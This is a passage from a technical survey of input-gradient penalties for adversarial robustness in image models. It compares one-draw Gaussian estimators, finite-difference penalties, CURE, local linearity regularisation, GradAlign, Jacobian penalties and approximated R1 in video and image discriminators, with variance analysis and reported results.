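The same geometry explains why random noise is a much weaker attack than a chosen perturbation. To first order, the worst step of length ε raises the loss by ε‖g‖, while a step along a random unit vector u changes it by ε(g·u). The average of (g·u)² is ‖g‖²/d, because the squared components of g along any d perpendicular directions sum to ‖g‖². The typical change therefore has size ε‖g‖/√d, and half the time the loss decreases. For steps of equal length, the worst-case change is about 55 times the typical random change on CIFAR-10 and 388 times on ImageNet.

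The Gaussian perturbation has a length of about σ√d, which automatically corrects for this factor when the estimator measures the norm. But no such correction can recover the direction of g from one random slope.

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) derived the √d gap for linear classifiers. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extended it to an attacker who can choose any perturbation within a random subspace of m dimensions. The smallest perturbation in the subspace that changes the class is about √(d/m) times as long as the smallest one in the full space. If m is 1% of d, it is only about ten times as long.

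They proved this for linear classifiers and for classifiers whose decision boundaries curve little enough. They also tested it on 1,000 images for each of four networks, two small ones on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and two larger ones on ImageNet. For subspaces with dimension as low as 1% of d, the average distance was between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted distance. The prediction is less precise for a single random direction, because that direction can be almost perpendicular to g.

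Averaging draws has a similar effect to enlarging the subspace. The best direction within the span of 128 random vectors has a typical cosine of √(128/3,072), or 0.20, with g. The average of 128 draws in the linear example has the same typical cosine.

### Why training can use such a noisy estimate

Stochastic gradient descent can tolerate noisy gradients. Over T steps in which the parameters barely change, the total movement along the exact update grows in proportion to T, while the sum of independent errors grows only in proportion to √T. Each step needs fresh draws of z, because reusing them would repeat the same error. Bias does not average out, so σ must still be small.

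Ordinary training is already very noisy, because each batch contains only a few of the examples. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) measures this noise with the gradient noise scale, which is the total variance of a single example's gradient divided by the squared length of the average gradient. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it ranged from 2,000 to 100,000 during the main phase of training.

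The random draws add more to the noise scale when more of the total gradient comes from the penalty. Suppose M is a multiple of the identity, all examples have the same exact penalty gradient, and this gradient is a tenth as long as the total. The draws then add (d + 1)/100 to the noise scale, which is about 31 for CIFAR-10 and 1,505 for ImageNet. The ImageNet figure is below the lowest noise scale that McCandlish and colleagues measured on that dataset. If the penalty gradient is as long as the total, the draws add 150,529 for ImageNet, which is above the highest they measured. The draws add even more if the penalty gradients of different examples partly cancel, because the noise does not cancel with them.

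### The price in learning rate, penalty weight and time

In McCandlish and colleagues' model, noise divides both the best learning rate and the best possible progress per step by 1 + N/B, where N is the noise scale and B is the batch size. For the linear loss trained on the penalty alone with a batch size of 128, this factor is 25 with 3,072 inputs and 1,177 with 150,528. With B = 1, the formula gives d + 2, which matches the slowdown for one Gaussian draw per step in Shukla and Shin's convergence analysis for quadratic functions.

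The linear example also shows how the learning rate η and the penalty weight λ limit each other. With the exact penalty, each step multiplies w by 1 − ηλ. With one independent draw for each of B examples,

E‖w_new‖² = ‖w‖² [1 − 2ηλ + (ηλ)²(1 + (d + 1)/B)]

The last term grows with the noise. If ηλ is too large, the expected length of w increases even though every estimate is correct on average. The table gives the limits for B = 128.

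| | Exact penalty | One draw, 3,072 inputs | One draw, 150,528 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest stable ηλ | 2 | 0.08 | 0.0017 |
| Largest stable λ if η = 0.1 | 20 | 0.8 | 0.017 |
| Steps to halve ‖w‖² at the best ηλ | 1 | 17 | 816 |

A heavier penalty than the limit allows requires either a larger batch or a lower learning rate, which also slows training on the ordinary loss. The delay of 816 steps may be acceptable, since one pass through ImageNet takes about 10,000 steps at this batch size.

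These figures apply to plain gradient descent. *Adaptive Batch Sizes Using Non-Euclidean Gradient Noise Scales* (2026) notes that the original noise scale was derived for optimisers that do not normalise the gradient. With Adam, McCandlish and colleagues found that the best learning rate grew as the batch size raised to a power between 0.5 and 1, then levelled off. Adam divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, which includes the noise, so a noisy penalty also shortens the steps taken on the ordinary loss.

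### Assumptions that real networks break

Kinks break the smoothness assumption and make the variance depend on σ. In the earlier example of a single ReLU unit with evenly spread inputs, the estimate's derivative with respect to the bias b has the correct average of 0.5, but its average square is about 1.06/σ. Its standard deviation is therefore about 10 at σ = 0.01 and 103 at σ = 0.0001. The variance grows without limit as σ shrinks, whereas for a smooth loss it settles at a finite value. A ReLU network may need a larger σ than the estimate's bias alone would suggest.

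The matrix M is also unknown in a real network, differs between examples and changes during training. The relative variance could be anywhere from 2 to more than d + 1. Developers can measure it on a few batches by comparing several one-draw gradients with the exact gradient from double backpropagation. Measuring each layer separately would be best, because a noisy component may not be visible in a single total, as in the cross-entropy example.

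The predictions about learning rates depend on further assumptions. McCandlish and colleagues treat the loss as quadratic in the parameters and consider only the next step, and their simplified noise scale also assumes equal curvature in every direction. They call their assumptions unfounded, but found that the simplified noise scale generally predicted the largest useful batch size to within an order of magnitude. They did not test it on gradient penalties.

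### Ways to reduce the variance

The table compares several remedies for the linear loss with CIFAR-10 inputs. The counts of forward and backward passes are for one example and include those for the ordinary loss.

| Method | Passes | Relative variance | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Gaussian draw | 4 | d + 1 | 55 |
| Eight independent draws | 18 | (d + 1)/8 | 19.6 |
| Eight orthogonal draws | 18 | d/8 − 1 | 19.6 |
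| 3,072 orthogonal draws | 6,146 | 0 | 0 |
| One exact directional derivative | About 4 | d + 1 | 55 |
| Finite difference along the gradient | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Double backpropagation | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Taking more than one draw per example is an inefficient use of computation. K draws can share the clean evaluation, but each needs its own forward and backward pass, for 2(K + 1) passes in total. Two draws therefore take more passes than the exact penalty, and the estimate is still noisy. Using the same computation on new examples, with one draw each, gives at least half as many draws and also reduces the noise from sampling examples.

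Orthogonal draws avoid measuring the same direction twice, and *Lifting Architectural Constraints of Injective Flows* (2023) uses them when it takes more than one draw. A few random directions in 3,072 dimensions are already nearly perpendicular, so making them exactly perpendicular gains almost nothing until the number of draws K is a substantial fraction of the dimension d. For a single draw of fixed length √d, the relative variance is d − 1, as *On the Optimal Construction of Unbiased Gradient Estimators for Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025) also derives.

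Forward-mode automatic differentiation computes g·z exactly. It carries the derivative along z through the network alongside the ordinary values, and Shukla and Shin put the computation at 2 to 2.5 times that of evaluating the function alone. This removes the bias and the need to choose σ, but the variance from the random direction remains. Forward mode normally also saves memory because it does not store intermediate values, but most of that saving disappears here because training has to backpropagate through the result to compute the parameter gradients. With ReLU, the exact derivative also does not capture the effect of moving the kinks.

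Choosing directions that are likely to matter is more effective. *Towards Scalable Backpropagation-Free Gradient Estimation* (2025) discusses drawing them from a small subspace aligned with the gradient. One such method introduced a bias but significantly outperformed fully random perturbations because its variance was much lower. Those experiments estimated the gradient for ordinary training, not a gradient penalty.

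Hutch++, one of the most advanced methods for estimating traces, takes this idea further. As Epperly and colleagues describe it, the method first multiplies the matrix by a few random vectors to find its most important directions, computes their share of the trace exactly, and uses random sampling only for the rest. For ggᵀ, one multiplication is enough, because ggᵀz is always a multiple of g, which leaves nothing to sample. But multiplying by ggᵀ requires g, which takes a backward pass to compute. With g known, a single finite difference along it measures the norm without random sampling.

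## A finite difference along the gradient direction

Finlay and Oberman used this idea to train networks without second derivatives. They compute g by ordinary backpropagation and then measure the slope of the loss with one small step along it. For each training example, the software does the following:

1. A forward and a backward pass compute ℓ(x) and g.
2. It divides g by its Euclidean length to get a unit direction u, or sets u to zero if g is zero.
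3. It detaches u, so that later derivatives treat u as a constant.
4. Another forward pass computes the loss at x + hu, where h is the step size, 0.01 by default.
5. It adds (λ/2)(ℓ(x + hu) − ℓ(x))²/h² to the loss and backpropagates to the parameters through both evaluations.

The image and the parameters fully determine u, so the penalty has no sampling variance.

### Why the direction can stay constant

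The direction u depends on the parameters, so treating it as a constant might seem to give the wrong derivative. For small h, the difference quotient approaches g·u, which equals ‖g‖. With u constant, the parameter derivative of (g·u)² is 2(g·u)Mu, where M is again the matrix of mixed second derivatives. Substituting u = g/‖g‖ gives

2‖g‖ · Mg/‖g‖ = 2Mg

As h goes to zero, detaching u still gives the gradient of the exact penalty. Because u always has length 1, a small change in the parameters can only rotate it. This moves u at right angles to g, which leaves g·u unchanged to first order. With a finite h, the gradient at x + hu may point in a slightly different direction from g, in which case detaching u causes an error proportional to h.

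### Passes and measured speed

The method takes five passes: a forward and a backward pass to find u, a forward pass at x + hu, and a backward pass through each of the two evaluations. That is one more than Flake and Pearlmutter's algorithm needs for the exact penalty. Even so, Finlay and Oberman found that finite differences were about 10% faster than double backpropagation on MNIST networks and about 50% faster on CIFAR-10 networks.

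The training times in the 2021 journal version help to explain this. On CIFAR-10, Finlay and Oberman needed 2.06 hours for ordinary training, 5.15 for the finite difference and 9.89 for double backpropagation. The finite difference took 2.5 times as long as ordinary training, as expected from five passes instead of two. Double backpropagation took 4.8 times as long, far more than its number of passes would suggest, but Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues later ran it in only about 2.5 times the ordinary training time. Much of the finite difference's speed advantage over double backpropagation therefore probably came from slow second derivatives in the software of the time, and it may not carry over to other networks and libraries.

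### The sign vector for per-pixel attacks

For l-infinity attacks, Finlay and Oberman replace u with sign(g)/√d, where d is the number of input values. The division by √d keeps the length of the vector at 1. The slope along this direction is

g·sign(g)/√d = ‖g‖₁/√d

so the squared difference quotient estimates ‖g‖₁²/d. Finlay and Oberman describe it as an approximation of the squared l1 norm and do not mention the factor of d. On CIFAR-10 the factor is 3,072, so λ = 1 in their method corresponds to a weight of only about 0.0003 on the squared l1 norm itself.

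Detaching also works for the sign vector. A small change in the parameters doesn't affect the signs unless an entry of g crosses zero, and that entry adds nothing to the norm when it is zero.

### Results against adversarial training

Finlay and Oberman trained a ResNeXt-34 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, both with ReLU activations. They attacked 1,000 randomly chosen images from each dataset with PGD, the Carlini–Wagner attack, the Boundary attack (which uses only the network's decisions) and the LogBarrier attack (which uses information about the decision boundary). For each image, they kept the smallest successful perturbation any of the four attacks found. PGD found it for most images, but one of the other attacks found it for a significant share.

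The table gives CIFAR-10 error rates in per cent under l-infinity attacks. The penalties use the l1 norm with λ = 1. The "for free" method is a fast form of adversarial training that updates the perturbation and the parameters at the same time.

| Training | Clean | 2/255 | 8/255 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.36 | 70.82 | 98.94 | 2.06 |
| Finite-difference penalty | 9.02 | 18.47 | 58.69 | 5.15 |
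| Exact penalty | 12.62 | 33.95 | 80.37 | 9.89 |
| Adversarial, seven steps at 2/255 | 6.17 | 16.80 | 53.90 | 10.82 |
| Adversarial, seven steps at 8/255 | 16.33 | 22.86 | 46.02 | 12.10 |
| Adversarial, "for free" | 19.94 | 34.09 | 61.48 | 2.04 |

The 2019 preprint gives the step size h for these runs as 0.01. The journal version lists h = 0.1 for the 58.69% result and reports 69.91% for h = 0.01, so the best result depended on a step ten times the default.

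Finlay and Oberman call the penalty competitive and put the advantage of adversarial training at about five points. At 8/255, the five-point figure holds only for the network trained on 2/255 attacks. The network trained for the larger budget leads by 12.7 points, far more than chance would explain with 1,000 images. The network trained at 2/255 also has a lower error than the penalised one on clean images and at both budgets. The penalty's advantage was speed, since training with it took less than half as long as seven-step training.

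Faster adversarial training soon weakened that advantage. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) tested a method that takes one gradient step from a random starting point and needs about four passes per update. A ResNet-18 trained this way kept 45.10% accuracy under PGD at 8/255, compared with 41.31% for Finlay and Oberman's penalised network. Its clean accuracy was lower, at 84.32% compared with 90.98%. The comparison is rough because the networks and attacks differ.

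On ImageNet, Finlay and Oberman measured top-5 error, the share of images whose correct class is not among the network's five highest-scoring classes. They used the l2 penalty even for l-infinity attacks. With λ = 1, top-5 error rose from 6.94% to 10.26% on clean images and fell from 90.21% to 52.79% under attacks of size 2/255. At 8/255 it was still 95.93%, against 98.94% without the penalty, so the network had almost no robustness at that attack size. Training with the penalty took 33.87 hours on four GPUs, 67% longer than the 20.30 hours for ordinary training, although the paper's introduction gives the increase as 50%. Finlay and Oberman did not compare the network with an adversarially trained one on ImageNet because training one would have taken too long.

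The penalty did better against l2 attacks. On CIFAR-10, the average distance to the nearest adversarial image was 0.81 with the l2 penalty at λ = 1, 0.74 with adversarial training at 8/255 and 0.12 with ordinary training. But the penalised network misclassified 20.31% of clean images, four percentage points more than the adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network had trained on l-infinity attacks, so a fair test would need one trained on l2 attacks. On ImageNet, the penalty increased the average distance from 0.55 to 1.75.

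### Gradient masking and later evaluation standards

Finlay and Oberman concluded that their penalty does not cause gradient masking. Their tests support this fairly well, because the Boundary attack does not use gradients, and they took the best of four attacks on each image, which guards against any one attack failing.

Finlay and Oberman's theoretical checks are weaker. For the penalised CIFAR-10 network, the bound based on margin, gradient and linearisation error limited the error to 55.30% at a perturbation of 8/255, but the attacks reached 58.69%, so the estimated linearisation error was evidently too low. They also used randomised smoothing, which averages a network's predictions over many noisy copies of an image and can guarantee that the averaged prediction won't change within a certain distance of the image. At an l2 distance of 0.5, the guaranteed error was 63% for the penalised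 network and 92% for the ordinary one. A method designed for smoothing had already reached 43%. The guarantee applies to the averaged predictions, not to the single network that the attacks targeted.

Finlay and Oberman's tests predate AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein proposed as the minimum test for any new defence. Croce and Hein found that PGD with a fixed step size often stops making progress after a few iterations, so running it for longer may not make it stronger. Retesting with AutoAttack would probably lower the penalised network's accuracy at least slightly. For example, the accuracy of Andriushchenko and Flammarion's one-step network fell from 45.10% under PGD to 42.80% under AutoAttack. A complete collapse in accuracy seems unlikely, given the range of attacks that Finlay and Oberman used.

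### Does the finite step also penalise curvature?

Finlay and Oberman argue that a finite step also controls the linearisation error. The error of the difference quotient is at most ω(h)/h, where ω(h) is the largest linearisation error over steps of length h. From this they conclude that minimising the penalty also reduces ω(h).

Expanding the loss along u shows how far this holds. If κ is the curvature in that direction, then

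(ℓ(x + hu) − ℓ(x))/h = ‖g‖ + hκ/2 + terms of order h²

Positive curvature along g, a direction that an attacker would use, increases the penalty. Suppose that ‖g‖ = 1 and h = 0.1. A curvature of 17.7 along g then raises the squared estimate from 1 to about 3.55. With a Gaussian perturbation of the same typical length, the same curvature would raise the estimate by less than 0.1%, because the perturbation mostly points in other directions. The step along g is therefore much better than a random one for penalising harmful curvature.

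But negative curvature lowers the penalty. With κ = −20, the two terms cancel. The loss rises at first but returns to its starting value at the end of the step, so the penalty is zero even though the slope at x is 1. Curvature in other directions has no direct effect on the penalty. A small penalty therefore does not guarantee a small ω(h).

The journal version tested different step sizes on CIFAR-10 with the l1 penalty and λ = 1.

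| Step size h | Clean error | Error at 2/255 | Error at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 39.68 | 50.95 | 84.20 |
| 0.001 | 25.84 | 38.81 | 78.65 |
| 0.01 | 14.47 | 26.54 | 69.91 |
| 0.1 | 9.02 | 18.47 | 58.69 |
| 1 | 5.51 | 45.93 | 83.86 |

Lengthening the step helped up to h = 0.1, which moves each pixel by about half a grey level out of 255. At h = 1 most of the robustness at 8/255 disappeared, probably because training curved the loss surface instead of flattening it, which is also why one-step adversarial training fails. The finite-difference penalty is closely related to that method. An earlier version by Finlay and colleagues added the unsquared term ε(ℓ(x + hu) − ℓ(x))/h to the loss, with h = 0.001. If h equals ε, the total is ℓ(x + εu), the loss of one-step adversarial training.

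The improvement between h = 0.0001 and h = 0.1 fits Finlay and Oberman's argument but does not prove it. In their l2 experiments, the exact penalty with λ = 1 barely reduced the average gradient norm, from 3.05 to 2.75, while the finite difference reduced it to 0.35. Because the exact penalty did so little to shrink the gradient, we cannot tell from this comparison how much robustness came from lower curvature. These were ReLU networks, so much of the finite step's advantage may come from capturing how the kinks move. Kinks would also explain the poor results at very small h, where the training signal from them becomes erratic. Rounding errors may have contributed too.

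### Penalising the linearisation error directly

Other methods penalise the bending of the loss directly. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, observed that adversarial training greatly reduces the curvature of the loss. They also worked out how curvature shortens the distance to an adversarial input when the loss is quadratic. With a loss margin c and a largest curvature ν, the distance is at least

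(‖g‖/ν)(√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1)

With ‖g‖ = 1 and c = 0.5, this is 0.5 as ν approaches zero but only 0.19 when ν = 17.7.

Their method, CURE, penalises the change in the input gradient over a finite step:

‖∇ℓ(x + hu) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²

Here u is the normalised sign vector. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues chose a direction related to the gradient because the gradient tends to align with the direction of highest curvature. The gradient's average cosine with that direction was 0.43 in an ordinary network and 0.90 after adversarial fine-tuning, compared with about 0.02 for random directions. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a wide residual network trained with CURE had 41.4% accuracy under PGD, compared with 45.8% for adversarial training.

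CURE looked weaker in later tests. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (Qin, Martens and colleagues, 2019) attacked a published CURE network with a method that tries every wrong class as its target, and the network's accuracy fell to 37.57%. The paper's own CURE network, which used a smooth activation and a different learning-rate schedule, reached 45.43%.

Mustafa, Vandermeulen and Kloft (2020), in *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks*, search for the direction of largest curvature instead of assuming that it lies near the gradient. They penalise the slope and the largest curvature of the difference between the correct logit and each of the others. They find each direction with ten steps of gradient ascent, using Hessian-vector products. On Fashion-MNIST, a benchmark of small clothing images, this gave better robustness than penalising only the slopes, but adversarial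 training was better still at small and moderate budgets. They tested the method only on Fashion-MNIST and MNIST and call the results preliminary.

Qin and colleagues penalise the linearisation error itself. Their local linearity regularisation uses a few PGD steps to find the permitted perturbation v that maximises

|ℓ(x + v) − ℓ(x) − g·v|

It then penalises this error and the size of g·v. The error term alone can limit the slope, because cross-entropy curves as the predicted probabilities change. If p is the probability of the correct class and γ is the largest error, then |g·v| is at most about √(2γ/p).

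On ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 4/255, a ResNet-152 trained this way with two search steps kept 47.0% accuracy after 7 hours of training, compared with 39.7% after 36 hours of adversarial training with 30 steps. The best adversarially trained network in Bunzel's 2026 survey is about 15 points more robust at the same perturbation size, though it has a newer architecture. The method's advantage over adversarial training with few steps is also less clear than it first seemed. In Qin and colleagues' tests, adversarial training with two steps gave no robustness on CIFAR-10, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion reached 48.43% with two steps after choosing a better step size.

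Andriushchenko and Flammarion developed gradient alignment (GradAlign) to prevent the sudden failure of one-step adversarial training. In one such failure, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to zero within a single epoch, as the average cosine between the input gradients at an image and at a randomly perturbed copy fell from 0.95 to 0.05. GradAlign adds a penalty of 1 minus this cosine. With it, one-step training on CIFAR-10 reached 44.54% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. Training was about three times slower because the penalty contains input gradients and so requires double backpropagation. CURE and local linearity regularisation also require double backpropagation.

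GradAlign did not produce robust networks without adversarial training. A linear two-class classifier illustrates the reason. Its input gradient has the same direction everywhere, so GradAlign's penalty is zero however steep the classifier is. CURE and the gradient penalty do depend on steepness. But when Andriushchenko and Flammarion combined each penalty with one-step adversarial training at 16/255, GradAlign had the highest accuracy under PGD, at 28.88%. CURE reached 25.38%, and the squared l2 gradient penalty reached 13.64%, with results that varied widely between runs.

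Later work found simpler ways to prevent the failure. In *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) obtained better results in half the training time by aligning the logits instead of the gradients. They also found that adding noise to the images could replace alignment. GradAlign remains a standard baseline for fast adversarial training, for example in *SORA* (2026).

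## Single random draws in practice: Jacobians, denoisers and discriminators

Researchers have used penalties based on a single random draw to train classifiers, image denoisers and video generators, often with good results. Some of these penalties put random weights on the model's outputs and then differentiate exactly with respect to the input. Others perturb the input at random, as the one-sample Gaussian estimator does, which usually requires far more random numbers. Most of these studies did not include attacks on the trained model.

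### Random weights on the outputs

Penalising every entry of a classifier's logit Jacobian J normally takes one backward pass for each class. Varga and colleagues used a single pass by drawing a standard normal weight for each class, summing the weighted logits, and penalising the squared norm of the gradient of the sum with respect to the input. If r is the vector of weights, this gradient is Jᵀr, and the average of ‖Jᵀr‖² over r is ‖J‖², the sum of the squared entries of J.

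Their aim was better accuracy on clean images. The random penalty gave the best results on CIFAR-10 with reduced training sets, while the exact penalty on the loss gradient did best on MNIST. Choosing one class at random helped less than weighting all of them. The published code draws one set of weights for the whole batch, so random errors do not average out across its images.

Hoffman and colleagues drew separate weights for each image. For K classes, their algorithm does the following for each training example:

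1. It draws K standard normal values and scales them to form a vector v of length 1.
2. It multiplies each logit by its entry in v and adds up the results.
3. It backpropagates from this sum to the input, which gives Jᵀv.
4. It adds (λ/2)K‖Jᵀv‖² to the loss and backpropagates to the parameters, differentiating through the previous pass.

The factor K makes up for scaling v to length 1. The paper's algorithm includes it, but one formula leaves it out, which would make the penalty ten times too weak for ten classes.

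To test whether one draw was enough, Hoffman and colleagues trained networks on MNIST with the penalty estimated from one random projection, estimated from three, or computed exactly. They trained each version five times, with batches of 100 images. Test accuracy and the size of the Jacobian were nearly identical for all three. This is good evidence that one draw of output weights can replace the exact penalty, but it comes from a small network with ten outputs and smooth tanh activations.

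With λ = 0.01, the penalty reduced the Jacobian norm on MNIST test images from 32.9 to 1.1 without lowering accuracy. In a small ReLU network on CIFAR-10, the norm fell from 115.1 to 4.0, and accuracy fell from 76.8% to 75.4%. Exact differentiation can therefore greatly reduce the Jacobian norm of a ReLU network, at least at this penalty strength.

Training took about 1.3 times as long as usual on MNIST, and about twice as long with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The method needs four passes through the network instead of two, so we would expect training to take twice as long. The slowdown is probably smaller on MNIST because the network is so small that fixed overheads take up much of each training step.

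### Ten outputs or thousands of inputs

Despite the match on MNIST, one random perturbation of the input may not work as well as random output weights. The two methods estimate the penalty's value about equally well. With ten classes, the standard deviation of one estimate is at most 1.2 times its mean for output weights, compared with 1.4 times for a Gaussian perturbation and a single loss. But the methods differ much more in the parameter gradient, which training uses.

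A linear classifier shows the difference. Suppose the logits are Wx, so that the Jacobian is the weight matrix W and the exact penalty ‖W‖² has the gradient 2W. One draw of output weights v estimates this gradient as

2Kv(vᵀW)

while one Gaussian perturbation z of the input gives

2(Wz)zᵀ

With output weights, each row of the update is a multiple of vᵀW, a random mixture of the K rows of W. An input perturbation instead makes each row a multiple of z, which is unrelated to W and nearly perpendicular to every row of W. The relative variance is K − 1 for output weights and d + 1 for input perturbations. The table gives the typical length of the error divided by the length of the exact update.

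| What is random | Random numbers per image | Relative error, one image | Relative error, batch of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output weights, 10 classes | 10 | 3.0 | 0.30 |
| Output weights, 1,000 classes | 1,000 | 32 | 3.2 |
| Input perturbation, MNIST | 784 | 28 | 2.8 |
| Input perturbation, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 55 | 5.5 |
| Input perturbation, ImageNet | 150,528 | 388 | 39 |

With batches of 100 MNIST images, randomly weighting the outputs gives an update whose error is about 30% of the exact update's length. Randomly perturbing the inputs instead would raise the error to nearly three times that length. Weighting the outputs also becomes noisy with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and Hoffman and colleagues did not compare their method with the exact penalty on that dataset.

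Random output weights save computation only when the penalty covers the whole Jacobian, because the loss gradient takes one backward pass anyway.

### Robustness of the Jacobian-penalised networks

Hoffman and colleagues tested their networks with random noise, PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the class. On MNIST, the Jacobian penalty improved robustness to all three, and it outperformed adversarial training against both attacks. Strengthening the penalty could typically double the distance to the nearest adversarial image the attacks found, with little loss of accuracy on clean images.

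However, the adversarial training in this comparison was weak. It used a single gradient step of at most 0.01, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The PGD test allowed changes of up to 32/255, or about 0.125, so the test perturbations were up to 12 times as large as any used in training.

On CIFAR-10, the penalty again helped against noise and the Carlini–Wagner attack. Results under PGD were mixed when the penalty was combined with adversarial training and the attack was strong enough to cause many errors. Hoffman and colleagues suspected that PGD was overestimating the distance to adversarial images. Their version of PGD took fixed steps along the sign of the cross-entropy gradient. Croce and Hein later identified the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss as reasons PGD can overestimate robustness.

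The Carlini–Wagner attack worked on the logits, so a vanishing cross-entropy gradient would not have stopped it. But it failed to fool the ResNet-18 on some CIFAR-10 images. Hoffman and colleagues left this problem unsolved because they had not carefully tuned the attack. On ImageNet, they trained one ResNet-18 at each penalty strength. The penalty made the network more resistant to both attacks but did not visibly improve its resistance to random noise.

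These experiments are reasonable evidence that an exactly differentiated Jacobian penalty can improve robustness. They do not show how it compares with strong adversarial training, and they include no gradient-free attack.

### One Gaussian draw in a denoiser

Scarvelis and Solomon perturbed the input to penalise the nuclear norm of a model's Jacobian, which is the sum of its singular values. This penalty encourages the model to respond to changes in only a few directions. That suits image denoising, because natural images vary in far fewer ways than their pixels could. But computing the nuclear norm directly is impractical for large images. If a model maps 1,024-by-1,024 colour images to images of the same size, storing a single Jacobian takes nearly 40 terabytes.

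Their main theorem avoids computing singular values. Suppose a model first applies a function h and then a function g. Penalising the nuclear norm of the whole model's Jacobian is then equivalent to penalising half the sum of the squared Jacobian norms of g and h, provided that both functions are flexible enough. Each squared norm can be estimated with a Gaussian perturbation ε of standard deviation σ, which gives the penalty

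(‖h(x + ε) − h(x)‖² + ‖g(h(x) + ε) − g(h(x))‖²) / (2σ²)

The first term perturbs the image, and the second perturbs the features that h computes from it.

The paper cites a test on a problem with a known solution as evidence that one draw is enough. But that test is described as using ten draws per training step, with batches of 10,000 points and models with only two or five inputs, so it is weak evidence for using one draw with thousands of inputs.

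The denoising experiment did use one draw. Scarvelis and Solomon trained a convolutional network on 288,049 noisy ImageNet photographs, without any clean ones. Each image was 128 by 128 pixels, giving 49,152 input values. The table compares their network with BM3D, a classical denoising method, and two other neural networks. Noise2Noise trains on pairs of noisy copies of the same image, and the supervised network trains on pairs of noisy and clean images. Scores are peak signal-to-noise ratios in decibels, where higher is better. The noise level is the standard deviation of the noise for pixel values between −1 and 1.

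| Method | ImageNet, noise 1 | ImageNet, noise 2 | CBSD68, noise 1 | CBSD68, noise 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM3D | 21.26 | 18.71 | 19.42 | 16.77 |
| One-draw Jacobian penalty | 23.10 | 21.05 | 21.08 | 19.10 |
| Noise2Noise | 23.12 | 21.21 | 20.37 | 19.37 |
| Supervised | 23.37 | 21.39 | 21.62 | 19.54 |

The penalised network came within 0.27 to 0.54 decibels of the supervised network, although it was trained without any clean images. At one validation image, its Jacobian's singular values fell off faster than the supervised network's, as intended.

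Scarvelis and Solomon acknowledge that this kind of estimate inevitably has some error. In the test with a known solution, the error slightly blurred edges that should have been sharp. They do not consider this a problem for denoising, but suggest more accurate estimators for applications where accuracy is critical.

A denoiser is also an easier case for a single random draw than a classifier's loss. It has as many outputs as inputs, so its Jacobian can have many large singular values, and the random errors along different directions then partly cancel within one draw. They cannot cancel this way for a single loss gradient. The denoiser's shared convolutional weights can also reduce the error. The test scores measure average image quality under random noise, not resistance to an attacker.

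### Approximated R1 in a video discriminator

Lin, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Adversarial Post-Training for One-Step Video Generation*, used the Gaussian estimator on a much larger scale. They trained a generator and a discriminator, each with eight billion parameters, against each other. The generator produced images or two-second videos in a single step, and the discriminator scored how real each sample looked.

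A standard way to stabilise such training is the R1 penalty, the squared norm of the gradient of the discriminator's score with respect to a real sample. Training with it requires second derivatives, which several of the tools Lin and colleagues used did not support. These included the software that split the model across processors, gradient checkpointing and FlashAttention, a fused routine for attention layers.

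They therefore replaced R1 with what they call approximated R1:

λ(D(x + noise) − D(x))²

Here D is the discriminator's score, x is a real image or video in compressed form, and the noise is one Gaussian draw. The paper sets λ to 100 and σ to 0.01 for images and 0.1 for videos.

The formula does not divide by the noise variance, so the penalty's strength depends on that variance. If σ is the standard deviation, the penalty is on average about the squared gradient norm multiplied by 0.01 for images and by 1 for videos. But the paper describes σ as the variance, which would make these factors 1 and 10. Anyone reusing the settings would need to find out which is correct.

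Without the penalty, the discriminator's loss quickly fell towards zero and training collapsed, leaving a generator that produced plain coloured images. Adding the penalty kept the loss above zero and training stable. This shows that the one-draw penalty was useful, but not how closely it matched exact R1, which the software could not run. The large batches, of 9,062 images or 2,048 videos, would also have averaged out much of the noise from the single draws.

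### What a pooled penalty misses

In *ROAD*, Li, You and Huang (2026) compared approximated R1 with exactly differentiated penalties. They also trained a one-step image generator, but their discriminator gives many logits per image, one for each patch at each of several levels of detail. The usual approach, pooled R1, averages the logits and penalises the gradient of the average.

The average can hide steep slopes, because slopes of opposite sign cancel, as they did in the summed-output penalty that Seck and colleagues used for classifiers. If the n logits have gradients a₁ to aₙ with mean ā, then

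(1/n) Σᵢ‖aᵢ‖² = ‖ā‖² + (1/n) Σᵢ‖aᵢ − ā‖²

Pooled R1 penalises only ‖ā‖², so it does not limit differences between the logits' gradients. Li and colleagues instead penalise the whole left-hand side, which they call Jacobian R1. They proved that it is an upper bound on the squared input gradient of the discriminator's loss on a real image, whereas pooled R1 gives no such bound.

Li and colleagues avoid a separate backward pass for each logit by summing the logits with random signs and differentiating that one sum exactly. The randomness is therefore in the outputs, as in Hoffman and colleagues' method. If the logits' gradients are perpendicular to one another, the estimate of the penalty's value has no random error.

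The table shows their results with SDXL, an image generation model. The score is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how much the statistics of generated images differ from those of real images, so lower is better.

| Penalty | Random element | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian R1 | One sign per logit | 11.03 |
| Pooled R1 | None | 12.08 |
| R1 on the image encoder's features | None | 13.65 |
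| Approximated R1 | One Gaussian perturbation | 14.49 |

Approximated R1 did worst, 2.41 points behind pooled R1. This is a rare direct comparison between a one-draw input perturbation and exact differentiation, and exact differentiation did better. Noise in the estimate may explain the gap, but the step size and the penalty's weight also affect the result, and changing either might have narrowed the gap.

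### Stable training and resistance to attack

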